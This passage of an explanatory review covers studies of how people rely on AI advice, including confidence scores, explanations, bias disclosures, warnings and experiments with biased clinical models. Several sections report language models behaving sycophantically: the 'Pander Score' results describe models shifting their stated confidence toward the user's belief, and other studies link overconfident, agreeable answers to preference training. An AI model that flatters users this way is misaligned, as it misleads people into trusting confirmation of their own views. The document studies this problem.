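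Participants with an overconfident AI correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Participants with an underconfident AI improved about as much. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned to use the scores well.

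These conditions were favourable for learning because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right from wrong so clearly that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Even with feedback, people may keep relying on a bad model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, reliance on advice from language models fell to about chance only among people who were already very confident in their own answers and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful.

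### The cost of a few confident errors

Feedback also exposes users to the model's worst mistakes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied the consequences with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then found out whether it was. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

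One group saw confidence scores that were a good guide throughout. Another group had ten ordinary questions, then five on which the AI was wrong but showed at least 70% confidence, and then 45 more ordinary ones. After the five errors, this group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78% against 89%) and won less per question (about 4.0 cents against 5.2). When the five were instead right answers shown with very low confidence, winnings fell slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

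Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of errors. One confident error did not significantly reduce bets, but three did. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five errors judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% in a group that had seen none. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had largely recovered, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 in the other group.

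The researchers used bets to measure trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own verdicts, so a low bet could also mean they doubted their ability to read the scores. Some caution was reasonable too, since they couldn't know the run of confident errors was over.

Confident errors on one subject also reduced trust on another. When the AI made them only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Users who catch a chatbot's bias on one subject may therefore also discount its good answers on others.

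### Confidence from real language models

The researchers in these AI experiments made up the confidence scores. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) instead used scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with the model's answers, and half of those answers were wrong. Some people saw no confidence information. Others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model had been least sure of. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

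None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which was 66% with no display, 65% with shaded words or scored steps, and 62% with one overall score. They also didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People with no display agreed with 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones, while those who saw an overall score agreed with 77% and 55%.

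Some displays changed behaviour in unhelpful ways. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, although it was meant to draw attention to possible errors. People who saw a score for each step made fewer web searches and clicked fewer links, perhaps because they treated the detailed display as a check in itself.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's scores were too confident to be much use. They had deliberately kept answers with poor scores to make the test realistic. The questions were also hard enough that people who looked for evidence might not have found the answer. The experiment shows that these scores didn't help, but scores that better reflected the model's errors might.

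Chatbots often express uncertainty in words instead of numbers, and the wording can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more effectively than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..."

Expressions of uncertainty help only if the model uses them when it is likely to be wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes research that found models were less accurate in English when they used words of certainty. It suggests that one cause is training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. The same kind of training can make a model agree with its users. This research predates the latest models, which may express certainty and doubt more accurately.

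Users may also ignore a confidence signal or mistake something else for one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in a model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

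### When confidence follows the user

A confidence score can show that an answer may be wrong, but not which way the model is biased. A user who sees 60% doesn't know whether a mistake would favour her own opinion, a sponsor or neither. The score could still prompt her to check the answer. But if the model is biased towards whatever she believes, it may also report higher confidence when it agrees with her.

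Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how much the wording of replies from 18 models changed with the user's apparent belief in a claim. They used AI to write more than 11,000 prompts about 349 factual claims, some sounding convinced and others doubtful, and to estimate how strongly each prompt and reply supported the claim. They removed prompts that gave the model new evidence, so that it had no good reason to change its view.

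The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, multiplied by 100. Both beliefs are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false. A score of 0 means the user's belief makes no difference to the one the model expresses. Among the leading models tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 28.

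Suppose a model with a score of 28 sounds 50% sure of a claim when the user seems undecided. Given the same evidence, it would sound about 40% sure to a user who seemed 20% sure, and about 60% sure to one who seemed 80% sure. Both users would hear some support for what they already thought.

The effect was larger when users gave the model a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a health notice with an exaggerated figure. On these prompts, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and GLM-5.2 scored 70. At 70, the same two users would hear about 27% and 73%. The scores are less certain than the ranking because they depended on which AI wrote the prompts and which ones judged the replies. Botas and colleagues tested only single replies, so they don't know whether the effect grows during a conversation.

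Older evidence on numerical confidence is more encouraging. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked models to predict the outcomes of conversations, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. Wrong suggestions from a simulated user lowered the models' accuracy by 21 to 45 percentage points. But estimates of the chance that each answer was right generally became more accurate when the user made a suggestion.

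That may overstate how well confidence scores would work in practice. The researchers used examples with known answers to convert each model's raw confidence into a probability, separately for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. When every suggestion was wrong, the conversion could account for the model usually being wrong too, but a real chatbot has no information about how often its user is mistaken.

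Sicilia and colleagues also asked participants how likely a model's explanation was to change their minds. Without a confidence score, participants found explanations slightly more convincing when a wrong suggestion had influenced the model. With a score, they found such explanations slightly less convincing, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the suggestion, so readers had little warning of its influence.

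It is also unclear whether making a model more sycophantic makes its confidence scores much less reliable. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to agree with users and found that the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

Personal disputes pose a further problem because there is no set of correct answers to check a chatbot's confidence against. If a chatbot says it is 90% sure the user behaved well, it has no record of outcomes to support that figure.

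A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not reveal a bias in which facts the model mentions. Batista and Griffiths describe sycophancy as a bias in how information is selected, whereas hallucination introduces falsehoods. In their number puzzle, the sycophantic AI misled people by picking examples that fit their guesses. It could have shown 100% confidence in every example, because all of them were valid. A booking assistant could likewise be 99% sure, and right, that every hotel it recommends has a pool, while leaving out cheaper hotels with pools.

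## Do explanations and stated limitations help users catch a biased model?

An explanation might reveal a bias that a confidence score does not, for example by showing that a booking assistant gave heavy weight to whether a hotel pays commission. A statement of limitations might warn users that the assistant often overlooks small hotels. Both are meant to help users spot the affected answers and correct only those. Most experiments on this have used models that make predictions about borrowers or patients, rather than using chatbots.

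### Explanations that showed gender or a stand-in for it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues showed 350 Americans short profiles of loan applicants, each with a model's prediction, and asked them to predict whether the applicants would repay on time. The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave the borrowers invented genders, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. A model trained on these data was biased against women.

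Some profiles stated the applicant's gender. Others instead named a university, which could act as a proxy, or stand-in, for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The model could therefore disadvantage women even when their gender wasn't stated. More than half of the participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how far each item in the profile had pushed the prediction towards repaying on time or paying late.

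Participants judged ten applicants, read a disclosure and then judged ten more. The disclosure said that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% minimum in a common legal test. Some of the participants who saw applicants' universities also got a chart showing which universities were associated with women. The rest learned only that models can use proxies, such as postcodes for race.

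The researchers measured fairness as parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. A parity of 1 would mean equal rates, and the model's own parity was 0.67. The table gives the changes, with statistically significant ones in bold.

| Profile showed | What the comparison added | Rating of the model as fair | Parity | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Explanations | **−0.89** | **−0.13** | **+4** |
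| Gender | Bias disclosure, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −1 |
| Gender | Bias disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −1 |
| Gender | Explanations and bias disclosure together | **−1.01** | +0.01 | +1 |
| University | Explanations | +0.11 | **−0.10** | **+2** |
| University | Bias disclosure, without explanations | −0.21 | +0.04 | 0 |
| University | Bias disclosure and college chart, without explanations | **−0.42** | +0.06 | **−2** |
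| University | Bias disclosure, with explanations | **−0.43** | **+0.10** | **−2** |
| University | Bias disclosure and college chart, with explanations | **−0.66** | **+0.16** | **−2** |
| University | Explanations and bias disclosure together | **−0.27** | −0.03 | +1 |
| University | Explanations, bias disclosure and college chart together | **−0.46** | +0.03 | +1 |

Explanations that mentioned gender made people much more likely to call the model unfair, but their acceptance rate for women also fell by 13 percentage points, while their rate for men barely changed. Explanations that mentioned universities didn't help people notice the bias, and the acceptance rate for women fell by 7 points.

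Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped them justify the model's predictions. Without explanations, people relied on their own opinions of the colleges, and one said they had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good school.

Disclosure undid much of the harm from the explanations. Among people who had explanations and saw universities, the full disclosure raised parity by 0.16, because they accepted more women. Without explanations, the same disclosure made the model seem less fair but didn't significantly change parity, perhaps because people couldn't see how much the college had counted in each case. People with both explanations and the full disclosure were not significantly fairer than people with neither.

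The effects of disclosure are also less certain than those of explanations. Every participant read some disclosure between the two rounds, so there was no comparison group to show how decisions would have changed without one. Participants also answered questions about the model's fairness before the disclosure, and those questions alone may have made some of them more careful.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the researchers built the data so that women repaid less often. Participants who favoured men would therefore score better, which is probably why explanations raised accuracy. Parity is also hard to interpret, since participants could raise it by approving women at random. The experiment shows whether participants favoured men less, but not whether they corrected the right predictions.

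### People who knew about the bias and deferred anyway

Some participants who read that the model was biased took this as information about the applicants. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another agreed that a man would repay because, according to the AI, men were more likely to.

Others accepted that the model was unfair but didn't know what to do about it. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts whether the prediction was biased. Some people mentioned the bias and then gave a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model. Some also had trouble remembering which colleges were which.

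People can also react too strongly to signs of bias. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted gender or similar features made an AI seem less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when doing so made the decisions less fair. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which compared models trained on balanced and unbalanced data, reports that some people relied too little on a model after noticing its systematic errors.

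The content of an explanation matters too. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations with persuasive extras that gave users no useful information about the model's bias, and found that these extras increased undeserved support for the model. By contrast, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations that directly addressed fairness helped in parole decisions. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control the size and direction of the bias, and they caution that the result may not carry over to real, high-performing models.

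### Information given before people use the model

Information about a model can also reassure people when it shouldn't. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a supposed AI system for reading facial expressions. Participants first saw a sample of its training data, with either all or half of the faces labeled correctly. Some then saw the system classify two White and two Black faces. In the biased version, it got both White faces right and both Black faces wrong.

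Participants noticed the bias to some extent. They rated the biased version 4.07 out of 7 for racial bias, compared with 1.70 for a version that got every face right. They may have attributed the errors to chance because they saw only four faces.

Among people who saw no examples of the system at work, confidence in its competence rose from 3.37 to 5.62 out of 7 as they found the training data more credible. Among those who saw the biased version, confidence rose only from 3.53 to 3.66. But they were still more willing to follow the system's judgements if they found its data credible. This may point to a problem with reliance, but Chen and Sundar asked only about willingness and didn't give people any advice to follow, so they didn't measure reliance itself.

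In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a statement of limitations on 418 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with a model's melanoma risk score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced it. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

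Before they started, the five groups received different introductions:

- **Low information.** This group saw no examples.
- **Positive examples.** This group saw two confident predictions.
- **Negative examples.** This group saw two unconfident predictions.
- **Both kinds of example.** This group saw one confident and one unconfident prediction.
- **Limitations.** This group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

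The researchers also assigned participants to one of five sets of images, on which the model performed better or worse.

Trust averaged about 70 out of 100, close to the accuracy people had encountered. Ventura and colleagues doubt that people were tracking accuracy and think the match may be a coincidence. They found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 images, but they couldn't get reliable results from the statistical models that would have tested this most directly.

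The statement of limitations had a modest effect. People who read it rated individual predictions differently from the low-information group. Their ratings of the system as a whole didn't differ once the researchers controlled for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI. Their ratings also didn't differ reliably from those of people who saw the same two examples without the statement, so the statement itself may have added little.

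Ventura and colleagues conclude that the images people saw mattered more than the introduction they were given. The set of images explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the model's performance, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. But this comparison exaggerates the role of experience, because the gap depends on the model's accuracy as well as on trust. If everyone rated their trust at 70, the gap would be 10 for a set on which the model was 80% accurate and zero for a set on which it was 70% accurate, even though nobody had learned anything. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of images explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so both effects were small and close in size.

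Participants had little chance to learn, because the researchers never told them which predictions were right. They could look at the scores and heatmaps, but most people can't diagnose melanoma from a photograph.

### When users can check the answer

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task that people could do well without help. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether each had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples, and participants then classified 25 more without it. The AI was right on 50 of the 60. It was always wrong on the other ten, which had one particular mix, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, though anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

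In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. The second and third experiments (198 and 243 people) used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
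|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants copied fewer of the AI's mistakes and made fewer of the same mistakes later. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stating the AI's error rate protects people better than stating its accuracy rate, but they found no significant difference when they directly compared the group told the error rate with the group told the accuracy rate.

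The warnings didn't increase errors on the other samples. Warned participants may have corrected the AI's advice selectively, which is the goal of disclosure. But they may instead have ignored the AI and counted the cells themselves, in which case the warnings did little harm because participants didn't need the advice.

The same general warning worked less well in the third experiment. While the AI was on, the warned and unwarned groups made about the same number of errors, and both made far more errors than people who never had the AI. Although the task was easy and the AI was right five times out of six, both AI-assisted groups averaged nearly four errors across all 60 samples, compared with about two for people working alone.

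After the AI was turned off, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from absorbing the bias. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so the second experiment is better evidence for that claim.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in both assisted groups said they had noticed the AI making errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Their overall trust was therefore roughly calibrated, but they still accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions. The bias also carried over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which assisted participants tended to classify in the direction of the AI's errors. In the first two experiments, warnings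 did not significantly reduce this tendency.

A general warning sometimes helped in the cell task but didn't stop autocomplete from shifting people's opinions. This may be because participants who doubted the AI could look at the cells again, while someone writing about the death penalty had nothing similar to check.

### Clinicians and a model that used the wrong evidence

Doctors have more relevant knowledge than people recruited online, but they also face harder questions. In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read about real patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They worked first without AI, then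 with a model that was sometimes reasonably accurate and sometimes deliberately biased.

The biases followed simple rules. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The trial registration on trials.co describes another model that always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

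Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit of 2.3 points with the biased model was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have undone well over half of the harm or none of it.

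The heatmaps contained evidence of the bias. For older patients, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is related to age but is little help in diagnosing pneumonia. In an example from the University of Michigan, the highlighted areas were clearly outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To catch the error, a clinician had to infer from a bright patch over a bone that the model was using the patient's age. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, about two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that patient demographics could bias an AI model in this way.

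Heatmaps may add little even to an ordinary model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

A system could withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians don't have to spot them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. One group saw all of the model's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. Clinicians in this second group first had to confirm that the message expressed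 no opinion about the patient.

The results below cover only the diagnoses for which the system would withhold the prediction.

| | Right treatment decision | Treated patients who didn't need it | Failed to treat patients who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unnecessary treatments, but they still missed more patients who needed treatment than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or paid more attention to the diagnoses that did have predictions.

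This was a favourable test because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a real system would have to estimate when it was wrong. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help people interpret the message, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more likely to be doctors.

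### What it takes to correct a single answer

To correct a biased answer, users need to see that the bias affected that answer, know how to adjust for it and be able to check the result. Vicente and Matute's participants could check the cells, so a warning was most likely to work there. Clinicians who saw the deferral message knew exactly where the model offered no help, but they still had to make a difficult diagnosis. Loan participants who read the full disclosure knew which way the model was biased, but they didn't know which women would repay.

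Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may know from a banner that the chatbot tends to side with users, but she can't tell whether it sided with her unfairly this time or check its judgment.

Comparing two cases can reveal more than looking at one. After the bias disclosure, one participant in Goyal and colleagues' study saw the model predict that a woman would pay late, and overrode it because the model had predicted that a man with the same occupation would repay. A chatbot user makes the same kind of comparison when she argues both sides of a quarrel. If the chatbot supports whichever side she argues, she has good reason to ignore both verdicts, though she still has to work out who was right.
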